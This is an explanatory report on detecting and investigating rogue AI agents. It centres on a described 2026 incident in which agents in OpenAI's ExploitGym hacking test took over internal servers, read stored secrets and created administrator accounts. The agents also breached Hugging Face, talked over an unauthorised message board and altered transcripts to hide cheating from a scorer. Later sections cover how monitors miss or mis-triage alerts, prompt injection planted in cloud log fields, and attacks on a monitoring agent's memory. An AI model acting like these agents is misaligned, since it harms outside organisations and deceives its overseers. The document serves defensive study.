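OpenAI's data also suggest that if a reviewer can read only a few runs closely, it would make sense to start with those that have been stuck the longest. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.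 This pattern comes from one incident, but any test operator can record failed attempts and time spent.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool raised an alert because accounts associated with the package server were making unusual calls to the systems that manage identities and permissions. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and stopped the active tests, though OpenAI does not give the exact time. By 14:43, agents had obtained credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool's own sensors. Just before 16:00, they gained full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud. In the first hours of July 20, about half a day after the alert, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages.

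The detector gave a useful warning, but much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems came after it. A better detector might have fired earlier. Even with the same detector, a team with the authority and tools to halt the tests within an hour would have prevented most of what followed.

The three alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, all came on weekends. With so few alerts, this may be a coincidence. But agents work through weekends, when an organisation may have fewer people on duty who know what a test is supposed to do.

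### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

The breach of Hugging Face also took place mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection system with catching it. The system uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in security alerts, and several signals together pointed to a compromise. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action was about 58 hours later, at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut their network access.

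Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Two summaries of it disagree about what went wrong. noze writes in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* that several security tools produced signals, but nothing combined them during the attack. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, a post for the security firm SecureLayer7, writes that the system did combine the signals but did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. Hugging Face's own disclosure supports Hatagale, since it says that correlating the signals revealed the compromise, although the correlation may have come late. Both summaries agree that the alert's severity was too low.

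The delay mattered because, according to noze, the agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's internal clusters at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, about 18 hours after they first obtained data. Paging the on-call team that morning or afternoon would have given people a chance to stop them before then. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

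Hugging Face already had a language model reading the alerts, and the failure came in the step from reading to waking someone up. An autonomous investigator might have followed up the weak alert, found more evidence and raised its severity. But a fixed rule could cover the step that failed, for example by paging a person whenever two independent security tools flag the same machine within an hour. The rule would sometimes wake people for nothing, and how often would depend on how independent the tools really are.

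The number of actions also affects the choice of detector. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, and Hatagale counts only 56 (0.3%) that moved data out. Most of the others led nowhere. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that AI agents increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". That makes an attack harder to reconstruct, which is why Hugging Face used a language model to analyse its logs. But it should also make the attack easier to notice, because each failed attempt is another chance for a detector to fire. A detector that fired only when data left would have missed nearly all of those chances.

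Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded actions through other organisations' detectors to see which action first triggers each one. Hatagale also suggests checking whether the same detectors fire during a normal working day, since a detector that stops the attack at the tenth action may also flag ordinary data processing.

### Two investigations of the same attack

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 20, while investigating the July 19 alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, which revealed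 the connection. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence, and they connected it by comparing credentials and server names. A computer can make this comparison with a fixed rule once both lists are available. If Hugging Face had sent the main AI developers the server names and accounts it found, OpenAI could have searched them for its own names automatically.

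An open-ended investigator could also have helped here, perhaps more than at any other point. On July 16, OpenAI already knew that its agents had recently taken over an internal server, and it learned that unidentified AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Someone checking whether OpenAI's own agents were responsible could have searched the package server's records for traffic to Hugging Face. They would probably have found some, because the agents had begun trying to fetch material from the site on July 8. Such a search is threat hunting, because no alert prompts it. The breach was over by then, but an answer on July 17 could have prevented the damage to OpenAI's own systems two days later.

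An AI investigator could have run that search if it had been given access to the records and a reason to suspect OpenAI's own models. An engineer could also have run it, if instructed to check for the company's own involvement whenever another organisation reported an attack by AI agents. That check is easy to add to a checklist now that such an attack has happened, but few people would have thought to include it before July 2026.

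### What METR could and could not establish

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and analysed the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs.

METR found that agents had successfully altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts (roughly 90). The altered parts did not show the commands that had actually run. All the alterations were small. The agents were trying to hide their cheating from an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts.

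OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors eventually see. It also found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. These statements are compatible with METR's finding if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR read. METR could not settle this because it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to check its claims. Still, 7% is high enough to justify keeping a second record outside the agents' control. Even if the agents meant only to fool a scorer, their alterations could also mislead an investigator.

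The agents hid their reasoning less well than their actions. OpenAI says the agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about their attempts at deception. A detector that reads this reasoning could catch an agent planning to alter a record, even if the altered record looks normal. It would miss agents that don't write such plans down.

METR's inquiry had several limits:

- It mostly covered July 7 to July 13. The agents' behaviour during earlier training, the later damage to OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope.
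- OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.
- The datasets left out a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity.
- There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

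METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges considering how its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but stands by its conclusions. These disclosures make the report more trustworthy, but they also show how much an outside investigation depends on the company it examines. In particular, METR provides no independent check on why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue.

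METR estimates that the inquiry used about $400,000 worth of model access, which works out at about $300 per transcript. Some of that went on experiments and on analysing the messages, so the close reading alone cost less. Even at a tenth of that price, reading millions of sessions this closely would be too expensive.

### OpenAI's new rule for pausing

After the incident, OpenAI extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts page people at any hour, who are allowed to end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

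People carry out this pause. OpenAI is still building a system that would terminate a test automatically if nobody responds to a page within a short time. It is also developing tools to halt every test of a given type across the company.

Under the new rule, a run with an unexplained severe alert should stop unless the on-call staff can show that nothing is wrong. On June 27, the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. If the same deadlines had applied to the alert of July 19, OpenAI would have paused the tests by about 13:03, well before the agents read the stored secrets. That assumes responders could have identified the right tests within the hour. The alert concerned accounts on a server that many jobs shared, so working out which jobs to stop was part of the investigation.

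Severity grades matter even more under such a rule. The rule would not have helped Hugging Face, where the alert's severity stayed too low to page anyone. It might not have stopped the June run either, if staff had classified a port sweep during a hacking test as a false alarm. OpenAI says it is developing triggers that set the severity for specific behaviours, including unauthorised communication between agents. A trigger for that behaviour would cover the June case, since the responders had already identified the message board.

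OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had already received a correct alert in June and let the run continue. Its case for its present safeguards is much stronger if the pause rule comes with the monitor.

OpenAI also tested "auto-review", a system from its coding product Codex in which a second model reviews actions that need special permission before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI doesn't say how many permitted actions it would also have flagged, and that number could be large in a hacking test. Auto-review can also ask the user to confirm a risky action, but a test with thousands of agents has no user waiting to answer.

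A third claim is less informative. OpenAI says that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' high-risk ExploitGym output as unsafe. Those safeguards are meant to detect dangerous hacking, and ExploitGym consists of hacking exercises, so they would presumably have flagged agents that were doing what OpenAI asked. That is why OpenAI had switched the safeguards off. To detect rogue activity in such a test, a detector needs information about which targets the agent may attack.

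### Other ways of finding out

A fixed detector gave the first warning in an earlier case at Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced Alibaba's coding agent ROME, reports that a managed firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the company's training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach internal systems and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When the violations kept happening, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with runs in which the agent was using tools and executing code.

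The firewall could do this without any rules about rogue AI, because its rules covered what the servers were allowed to connect to. People then found the cause by matching two sets of timestamps. OpenAI's responders did something similar when they traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym run. In both cases, the first alert described an ordinary security problem, and people learned that an AI agent was responsible only when they traced the cause. A company may never make that connection if separate teams hold its security logs and training records.

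Old records can reveal rogue activity that no detector flagged at the time. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs. It found that cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the model most responsible for the breach, and that agents in one of those runs had increasingly probed the systems around them. In some cases, training had rewarded the behaviour.

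The review also found that, over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. A detector could have raised an alarm during training if it had counted serious cases separately instead of only counting all unauthorised messages together, but someone would have had to choose that separate count in advance.

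The same search through old records showed that some evidence was available well before the July breach. Agents first wrote an arbitrary file to the package server on April 20. On May 26, a log of permitted web traffic recorded agents writing to a repository on Hugging Face's site. This was more than six weeks before the breach, though OpenAI has found no evidence that the two were connected. A rule that distinguished between reading web pages and sending data to them could have flagged the May 26 activity that day.

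When investigators review old records, they can use what they have learned since and run slow, expensive models. But the review comes too late to stop what the records show. It is also expensive, as the reported daily cost of OpenAI's wider search shows.

Outsiders also find cases. The volunteers who traced likely agent activity on public websites had no access to any developer's logs. They could see what the agents left in public, but usually not who was running them or what they had permission to do. A developer could check such reports against its own records, much as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials. Public reports are useful leads as long as the developer has a way to receive them and someone to investigate.

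### The incidents nobody noticed

These cases are a poor guide to how often monitoring works. An incident enters the public record only if someone notices it, recognises that an AI system was responsible, and discloses it. Noisy incidents are more likely to meet these conditions. OpenAI discovered the compromise of its package server in July because agents had used the server until it failed. An agent that made ten careful requests a day would not have caused an outage and might still be missing from the record.

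The selection also means that known incidents will tend to include too many failures of triage and too few failures of detection. An ignored alert leaves a record that investigators can find later, but if no detector fires, there may be nothing to find. So although much of the delay at OpenAI and Hugging Face came after a detector had fired, this doesn't show that detectors are good enough and that people are the weak point.

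Public cases also under-represent successful monitoring. When a detector fires early and someone stops the agent within minutes, the incident may appear only in an unpublished internal log. The public cases therefore cannot show what share of rogue activity monitors catch.

A developer can estimate part of the missing number if it has two ways of finding incidents. Suppose that a live monitor finds 30 incidents over some period, a later review of the same records finds 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The review found 20 of the monitor's 30, so it seems to catch about two-thirds of incidents. If its 40 are two-thirds of the total, the total is

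30 × 40 / 20 = 60.

The two methods together found 50 different incidents and missed an estimated 10. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes that the two methods miss incidents independently. But a live monitor and a later review may use similar models and the same logs, and both will find obvious incidents more easily than subtle ones. Their findings then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. If both lists held the same 30 incidents, the formula would give zero missed incidents, even if hundreds of others had left no trace in those logs. The developer can plant test cases to measure how often a monitor catches activity that its designers have thought of. For other kinds of activity, the developer needs a source that doesn't depend on its own records, such as reports from the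 organisations its agents contacted.

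## Which parts of the work need open-ended investigation?

Open-ended investigation, in which each finding decides where to look next, might have traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner. But much of the work around an alert is more routine than that. Four tasks make up most of it:

| Task | What people know at the start | Can they list the steps in advance? | When is it finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
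| Triage of one alert | The account, the action and the time | Mostly | Someone has a verdict and knows who must act |
| Reconstruction of an incident | That something happened, and some of the records | They can list the results they want, but only some of the queries | Every recovered action has a place in the timeline |
| Threat hunting | A suspicion at most | No | When the time or money runs out |
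| Response | The finding, and which actions the rules allow | Yes, on their own systems | The agent has lost its access and someone has checked |

### Triage: one alert, two methods

Take an invented alert. At 02:10 a detector flags an AI agent at a retailer for copying 4 gigabytes of files to a storage bucket (an online folder) that it has never used before. The analyst on duty works through a checklist:

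1. Is the agent on the company's approved list?
2. Does its current task explain the copy?
3. Does the company own the bucket?
4. Did the agent use its own credential from its usual machine?

The answer to the second question is no, because the agent's task is to write a weekly sales report, which doesn't obviously require copying files. The other answers are yes. Under the company's rules, a single "no" sends the alert to a senior analyst. A script could answer three of the questions, and a language model with a fixed prompt could answer the second, so this part of triage needs no planning. But it doesn't explain why the agent copied the files.

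The senior analyst first looks up who created the bucket and finds that a different agent, which writes code, did so 20 minutes before the copy. The analyst then checks what else the coding agent did that night and finds that it created a new access key. The analyst searches for uses of the key and sees that someone at an address outside the company used it to download the 4 gigabytes. A search for that address leads to a second bucket, which no detector had flagged. The alert was real, but the sales agent may only have carried out another agent's request.

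The analyst could not have planned to search for the outside address, because nobody knew it existed until the search for the key revealed it. Writing out every possible sequence of searches in advance is also impractical. The test company in *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) has 57 tables of logs, so there are 57⁵, or about 600 million, ways to choose one table for each of five lookups.

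The analyst chooses which links to follow. A fixed program could avoid that choice by following every link, fetching all the records that mention the bucket, then all the records that mention any account, file or address in those, and so on. But if each record mentions three such things, and each of them appears in 20 other records, the program would have 60 records after one round and 216,000 after three, most of them about ordinary work.

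Once the case is closed, engineers can turn the analyst's steps into a rule, so the next case of this kind needs only the checklist. Whenever an alert involves a new bucket, the rule looks up which account created it and lists every key that account created that day.

Triage also has to end in a verdict, and the costs of the two possible errors are very unequal. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, c the cost of having a person review it, and L the loss if a real one is dismissed. Automatic dismissal pays only if

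p < c / L.

If a review costs $10 and a missed case costs $100,000 on average, skipping the review saves money only when the probability that the alert is real is below 1 in 10,000. On the hypothetical platform with a two-stage monitor, the odds that an alert is real were about 0.094. Lowering them to 0.0001 requires evidence about 940 times as likely to turn up if the alert is false as if it is real. Written permission for exactly this copy might be strong enough, but a language model's plausible story about why the agent needed the files is not.

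An automated investigator should be able to return a verdict of "uncertain". *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a language-model workflow that starts from an alert with little context, pulls the relevant log entries and gives a verdict. The workflow gives more uncertain verdicts in return for fewer wrong ones. It did better than the baseline, but the experiments covered simple attacks such as repeated password guessing, and the results varied with the language model. The paper concludes only that the workflow automates some steps of an investigation or assists with them.

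### A bounded investigation

A language model could also do the senior analyst's search as a *bounded investigation*, which has four limits. The model can read records but cannot change anything. It is given one set question, such as "How did these files leave the company?", and may take only a fixed number of steps to investigate it. It then reports to a person, who decides what to do.

The model plans within a case. It chooses each query for what the answer might reveal, and it would choose differently if the tables held different data, so it passes the causal test for an agent. When it submits its report or runs out of steps, the operator clears its working memory and withdraws its access, and the next alert goes to a fresh copy with a new question. The detectors run all year but don't plan, so a monitor built this way has no planner whose goal outlasts one case.

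The limits on the model's access and memory need some care. Logs can contain passwords and keys, so read access alone can do harm, and a lookup on an outside website can carry data out of the company. The model should therefore have no access to stored secrets or outside connections. If each new copy of the model reads the reports of earlier copies, the case files become a long-term memory, even though no single copy has one. The files are still worth keeping, since a shared file might have linked OpenAI's alerts of June and July. They should be in plain language so that people can check what one copy passes on to the next.

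Lazer and colleagues describe a related proposal by Oesch and colleagues to give each security agent one stage of the work or a narrow part of one. They argue that this gives each agent fewer actions to choose from, makes it easier to train, and fits how security teams already divide their work.

### How well do language models investigate?

Some widely used tests provide little evidence about which parts of the work need open-ended investigation. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) gives models material that analysts work with, including reports of what malicious programs did when run in a closed environment, but its questions are multiple choice. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), which used part of the test, explains the two ways of scoring them. One gives credit only for choosing exactly the correct options. The other divides the number of correct options chosen by the number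 of options that are correct, chosen or both. If A, B and D are correct and a model picks A, B and C, it scores 0 by the first method and 2/4 by the second.

*OrgForge-IT* (2026) objects that such questions do not require a model to extract evidence from raw telemetry. The objection seems right, because the hard part in the retailer's case was finding the key and the outside address, and a list of answers would have revealed both.

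ExCyTIn-Bench comes closer to the real task. Wu and colleagues simulated eight attacks, modelled on real ones, against a fictional company on Microsoft's cloud, then built a graph linking each alert to the accounts, files and addresses it mentions. For each question, a language model received one alert and two things connected to it, and had to identify something connected to a different alert, often several links away. It had up to 25 steps to query a database, read the results and query again. It could only read data and had one question per run, so the setup is very nearly a bounded investigation.

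A correct answer earned 1 point. A wrong answer earned 0.4 for including the last intermediate finding on the route, 0.4² = 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. On 589 test questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average at 0.606, ahead of GPT-5.1 at 0.582. Because these averages include partial credit, the best model answered at most 61% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o, the oldest model listed, averaged 0.293. The two leaders date from late 2025, and the rise since GPT-4o suggests that current models would do better.

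In one investigation, for example, the reference solution needed two queries, one to find a user's ID and another to find the security identifier of that user's account. GPT-4o found the ID in the sign-in logs, then searched two tables of email records, found a message ID there, and used it to reach the right answer. A checklist written from the reference solution would not have included this route.

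Scores climbed between 5 and 15 steps, then levelled off between 15 and 25. The average for o4-mini, a small reasoning model, rose from about 0.07 with 5 steps to about 0.37 with 25. In this test, a limit of about 15 steps would have lowered scores only slightly. Newer models might make better use of a longer run, so a team should measure how its own model's scores change with the number of steps before setting the limit.

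The scores could understate or overstate the models' ability to investigate. The models had to work out what each table contained, and the share of their queries that ran successfully was closely correlated with their scores (0.86). A company could give its investigator a description of the tables. But Wu and colleagues built the questions from alerts, so every answer lay on a trail that a detector had already flagged.

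GPT-4o averaged 0.354 with a few worked examples in its prompt, and 0.563 when it also had up to three attempts and could criticise its failures in between. But the experiment used the correct answer to decide whether the model needed another attempt. Nobody has that answer during a real investigation, so the higher score reflects what the model can sometimes find rather than what it would report.

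### Reconstructing an incident

Reconstructing an incident starts with more information than triage does, because people already know that something happened. They can also specify what the reconstruction should produce. Hugging Face wanted a timeline, a list of traces that other defenders could search for, a map of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a way to tell real damage from activity meant to distract.

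The attack on Hugging Face left a record too long for people to read quickly. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of its findings, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13, or one every 22 seconds on average. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 37 eight-hour days to read them all. Hugging Face instead used language-model agents to analyze the whole record, and estimates that this took hours instead of the days the usual method would have taken.

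The records came mainly from logs that the intruding agent had left on an outside machine it used as a base. Hugging Face matched these logs with commands and with its own platform's logs, and grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters. The intruder had encrypted many of the instructions it sent and split them into pieces, and the language model helped decipher most of them.

Much of the reconstruction is closer to batch processing than to open-ended search. Engineers can specify in advance how to sort actions by time, match them to platform logs and list every credential they mention, and a program can repeat these steps 17,600 times. But deciphering a payload may take several attempts, each of which depends on how the last one failed. Deciding whether a burst of activity was a distraction takes judgement about what the intruder was trying to do, and someone had to realise that the outside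 machine would have useful logs. So a reconstruction needs some planning, but the questions stay the same throughout, and the work ends when each recovered action has been explained or marked as unexplained.

It is harder to tell whether the reconstruction is complete. Hugging Face could cover only the actions it recovered, and its main source was the intruder's own record, so the comparison with the platform's logs is very important. The company itself estimated that the reconstruction took hours instead of days, but a fast reconstruction can still be wrong. METR had the same difficulty judging completeness in its inquiry, which also relied on AI analysts.

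Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for the analysis, but its requests contained large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This also kept the intruder's data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an incident happens.

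### Threat hunting has no natural end

A hunter bases the first query on a suspicion, for example that an agent is hiding its traffic in software updates. Later queries depend on what the first one returns.

Finding nothing doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a rogue agent is active in a network, and that a hunt would find it 60% of the time. If the hunt finds nothing, the chance that an agent is there falls to

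0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3%.

A second, independent hunt that finds nothing lowers the probability that a rogue agent is present to about 1.7%, but no number of hunts lowers it to zero. A hunter whose goal was to make sure that no rogue agent is present would therefore always have a reason to keep going and to ask for more access, which is a good argument against giving an AI system this goal. Instead, the hunt has to end when it has used up a set budget.

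The evidence on how well language models hunt is thin and mostly discouraging. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a 2026 benchmark in which agents search raw Windows logs for the times of malicious events, without hints. According to the survey, frontier models "fail badly" at it. Models have quickly improved at answering questions about logs, so this result may not last long, but it fits an experiment in ExCyTIn-Bench. When Wu and colleagues removed the alerts from the database and left only the raw logs, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. It fell to 0.184 when the model also had to search all 44 days instead of only the period of the attack. Even then, the model had a question to answer and a place to start, which a hunter may not have.

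Alerts from fixed detectors are useful to an investigator as well as to the people who review the alerts. Better detectors may improve an investigation more than a smarter investigator would.

*OrgForge-IT* sets a task between triage and hunting. A model reads 51 days of an organisation's telemetry, seven days at a time, to find an insider who is abusing their access, and it isn't given a list of answers. The moving window keeps the cost down, but two steps taken three weeks apart never appear in the same window, so something else has to keep a record of the first.

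People can divide a hunt so that no AI system has to pursue it indefinitely. An analyst writes down a hypothesis, such as "an agent is using another agent's key", and a bounded investigation tests it. A language model can also suggest hypotheses, say 20 a week, for the analyst to choose from. Engineers can often turn a useful hypothesis into a detector by writing a query that runs every night. The drawback is that a bounded investigator can only report something odd it notices while looking for something else, whereas a persistent hunter might follow it at once.

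### The case for an agent that stays on duty

Supporters of agentic monitoring would give one system the whole job, and they have three good arguments. First, an agent can follow up an alert in seconds at any hour, while a person may take many minutes to begin. Second, it can combine information that is split across separate detectors. *OrgForge-IT* cites a 2025 result in which agents that compared email, server and network activity raised substantially fewer false alerts than detectors limited to one of these. Third, security staff are scarce. Lazer and colleagues put the worldwide shortage at almost four million.

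A bounded investigator offers most of these benefits too. It can start as soon as an alert fires, and it can read as many kinds of records as its owner allows. A permanent agent adds memory across cases and the ability to begin an investigation without an alert. Both features also make it harder to audit and easier to attack.

The number of queries matters with either design. On the hypothetical platform, at 25 queries per alert, investigating everything the first detector flagged would take about 250,000 queries a day, while investigating only what remained after the second stage would take about 2,700. An agent that also investigates activity that raised no alert could make any number of queries unless someone set a limit.

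Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) add in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that wide access can make an investigation worse. They argue that an agent with access to an account's full history will keep fetching records, nearly all of them harmless, until it has no room for more. It then has the same false alarms and costs as a detector that watches everything. Their system instead starts an investigation only when someone touches a decoy storage bucket, so the number of investigations depends on how often that happens, however busy the rest of the account is.

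The system groups the events around the decoy into sessions by identity, credential, network address and resource. An agent then looks up the context and writes a report. The prompt for the report includes only the fields that the agent has observed, because a model given a ten-field form and evidence for six of the fields tends to fill in all ten, and the invented entries read just like the others.

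Manivannan and Alharthi staged ten scenarios, such as listing, copying and deleting files. The system reconstructed nine completely, and they could trace every statement in its reports to a record. Each report took four to five minutes, most of it spent deliberately waiting for further events. Ten scenarios on one cloud service are too few to establish a success rate. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare the system with another method and that they scored the reports themselves.

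### Logs that the adversary helped to write

The same paper explains how prompt injection can reach a language model through cloud logs. Cloud services record some details exactly as the visitor supplied them, including file names and the text with which a program identifies itself. An intruder can therefore put instructions for the defender's model into the log by choosing a file name. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that decoys make this easier. A decoy is meant for intruders to touch, and one that accepts uploads lets them write whatever they like where a defender's model will probably read it.

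A misled model might repeat the intruder's version of events, run queries outside its assignment, or report invented traces that misdirect people. The risk is greatest when its other reports have been accurate, because people will then trust the wrong one.

They treat this as a design problem and separate the log fields that the cloud provider generates, such as the time and the account, from text supplied by the visitor. The system should group events using only the provider's fields. Before the visitor's text reaches the model, a program should shorten it, neutralise any special characters, mark where it begins and ends, and add a note that it is data and not an instruction. Their prototype groups events this way, but they have not built the rest, which they regard as a precondition for real use. The note is the weakest part of the plan, since it depends on the model obeying it and ignoring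 any instruction in the visitor's text.

An AI investigator can be exposed to a lot of text written by the system it is investigating. In Hugging Face's analysis, GLM-5.2 read thousands of actions that another AI system had written. Hugging Face reports no attempt to mislead the analysis, but an agent that expected an investigator could have left text to mislead it.

The limits on a bounded investigation reduce what an intruder can achieve by deceiving the model. If the model can only read and report, the worst direct result is a false report, which a person can compare with the provider's fields. If it can also change firewall rules, a successful deception might lead it to let the intruder in.

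### The monitor as a target

An intruder can also gradually degrade an agent that runs continuously. In *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built a prototype agent that uses a language model to monitor a network, then attacked it by replaying recorded traffic to overload it and by tampering with the file that stored its history. Both attacks degraded its performance. Its updates arrived late and its computing load rose.

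Flooding can overwhelm simple detectors too, but a language model does far more computing per record, so less traffic should be enough to overwhelm it. Tampering with stored history is a problem more specific to this kind of agent. Zambare and colleagues describe how altered records of past alerts could lead an agent to miss a repeated attack, and how misleading input could make it mistake an attack for a routine backup. Nobody can recompute six months of notes that an agent has written to itself, whereas a CUSUM detector, which also depends on its past, stores one number that a second machine can recompute from the original counts.

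Zambare and colleagues recommend isolating the agent's memory, checking its plans before it acts and watching for anomalies in the agent itself. Watching for anomalies requires another monitor. A second permanent agent would have the same weaknesses as the first, so there is a strong case for using a fixed detector, with a person reviewing its alerts. Starting a fresh copy of the agent for each case removes its long-term memory except for the case files, which need protection against tampering for the same reason the memory does.

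### Responses that people can authorise in advance

The response in the first hour after an alert rarely needs much creativity. A company can write a rule such as "If a High-severity alert names an agent's credential, suspend the credential for an hour and page its owner." OpenAI's new pause rule is similar. Such a rule suits actions that affect only the company's own systems and that someone can quickly undo. Suspending a credential qualifies, but deleting an account doesn't, because it can't be quickly undone. The rule also needs a list of exceptions for accounts whose suspension would do more harm than a short delay.

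Later steps depend more on what the investigation finds. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. A rule can cover the revocation once the affected credentials have been listed. Deciding which other secrets to replace means judging what else the intruder might have seen. A bounded investigator could recommend which ones to replace, and a person could approve the recommendation.

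The work gets harder when the trail leads to somebody else's computer. A company can ask the other owner for help, as OpenAI did when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials. Hugging Face went somewhat further while stopping the intrusion and retrieved some of the agent's logs from a machine that belonged to neither company. The agent had misused a service run there by another provider's customer. The whole reconstruction was based on those logs. Whether such a step is acceptable depends on the owner's consent and on what else is on the machine, so it should not be automatic. An automatic counter-attack would have been worse, because it would have hit an innocent party and left OpenAI's agents running.

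Knowing who is behind an attack matters even more to governments. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution was a key requirement for deciding how to respond internationally.

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers only the extreme case of a rogue AI that is spreading around the world and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. One option is a "hunter/killer AI", which would spread from system to system, find the rogue AI and remove it. The hunter/killer AI would need to break into computers and stay there, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control or share human aims.

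Vermeer doubts that the last two requirements are compatible. A hunter that waits for permission may lose to an opponent that doesn't, but one independent enough to win might become a second rogue AI. He sees one possible solution, which is to give the hunter whole data centres. The rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into, so the hunter's advantage might make up for its restrictions, but only if capability really depends on the amount of computing power available.

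He judges AI tools more likely to work than his two other options, shutting down the internet and using nuclear explosions in space to disable electronics. But he calls all such tools highly speculative, and his assessment rests on reasoning rather than experiments. He also considers only measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and with global reach. This excludes local measures, such as separating networks or cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks are likely to be critical to an overall strategy. The owner of a network or data centre can authorise those in advance.

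## When does an adaptive adversary force the monitor to change?

A detector that works well today may miss the same kind of activity next year, because ordinary work has changed or because an opponent has learned what the detector catches and stopped doing it. Engineers can update the detector in either case, but an opponent can respond to the update. Some monitors don't need to keep changing, because some fixed rules work even against an opponent who knows them.

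### Drift and adaptation

Suppose a company replaces the model behind its agents, and the new model makes three denied requests an hour instead of two. This is drift, because it would have happened without any monitor. Now suppose a script suspends an agent's credential after a burst of denied requests, and the agent spaces out its requests once it has the credential back. This is adaptation, because the monitor's response caused the change.

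Adaptation can happen without anyone intending it. If a developer throws away every training run that a detector flags, training will tend to favour behaviour that the detector doesn't flag, even if the model never encounters any sign of the detector. People who misuse agents can tell each other what got them blocked. An agent can also adapt within a single run, as OpenAI's agent did when it tried another route after the Medicare website refused it.

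Telemetry alone rarely shows whether a change is drift or adaptation. A company can get some evidence by running a second detector on different records and sending its alerts only to a few analysts, because an opponent can't respond to a detector that has no effect on it. If the main detector begins to miss cases that the second one still catches, adaptation is a likely explanation, although drift may have affected one set of records more than the other. However, analysts who act on the second detector's alerts may reveal that it exists.

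### Twelve years of Android malware

Some of the best measurements of decay come from classifiers that separate malicious Android apps from harmless ones. Researchers usually report the F1 score, which combines precision P with the share R of malicious apps that the classifier catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

A perfect classifier scores 1.

*TESSERACT* (2018) trained three published classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from 2015 and 2016. About 10% of the apps were malicious. The classifiers' average F1 scores were 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64. A conventional test mixes apps from all three years at random, which gives each classifier examples from the future that a real monitor wouldn't have. In that test, the first two classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.83.

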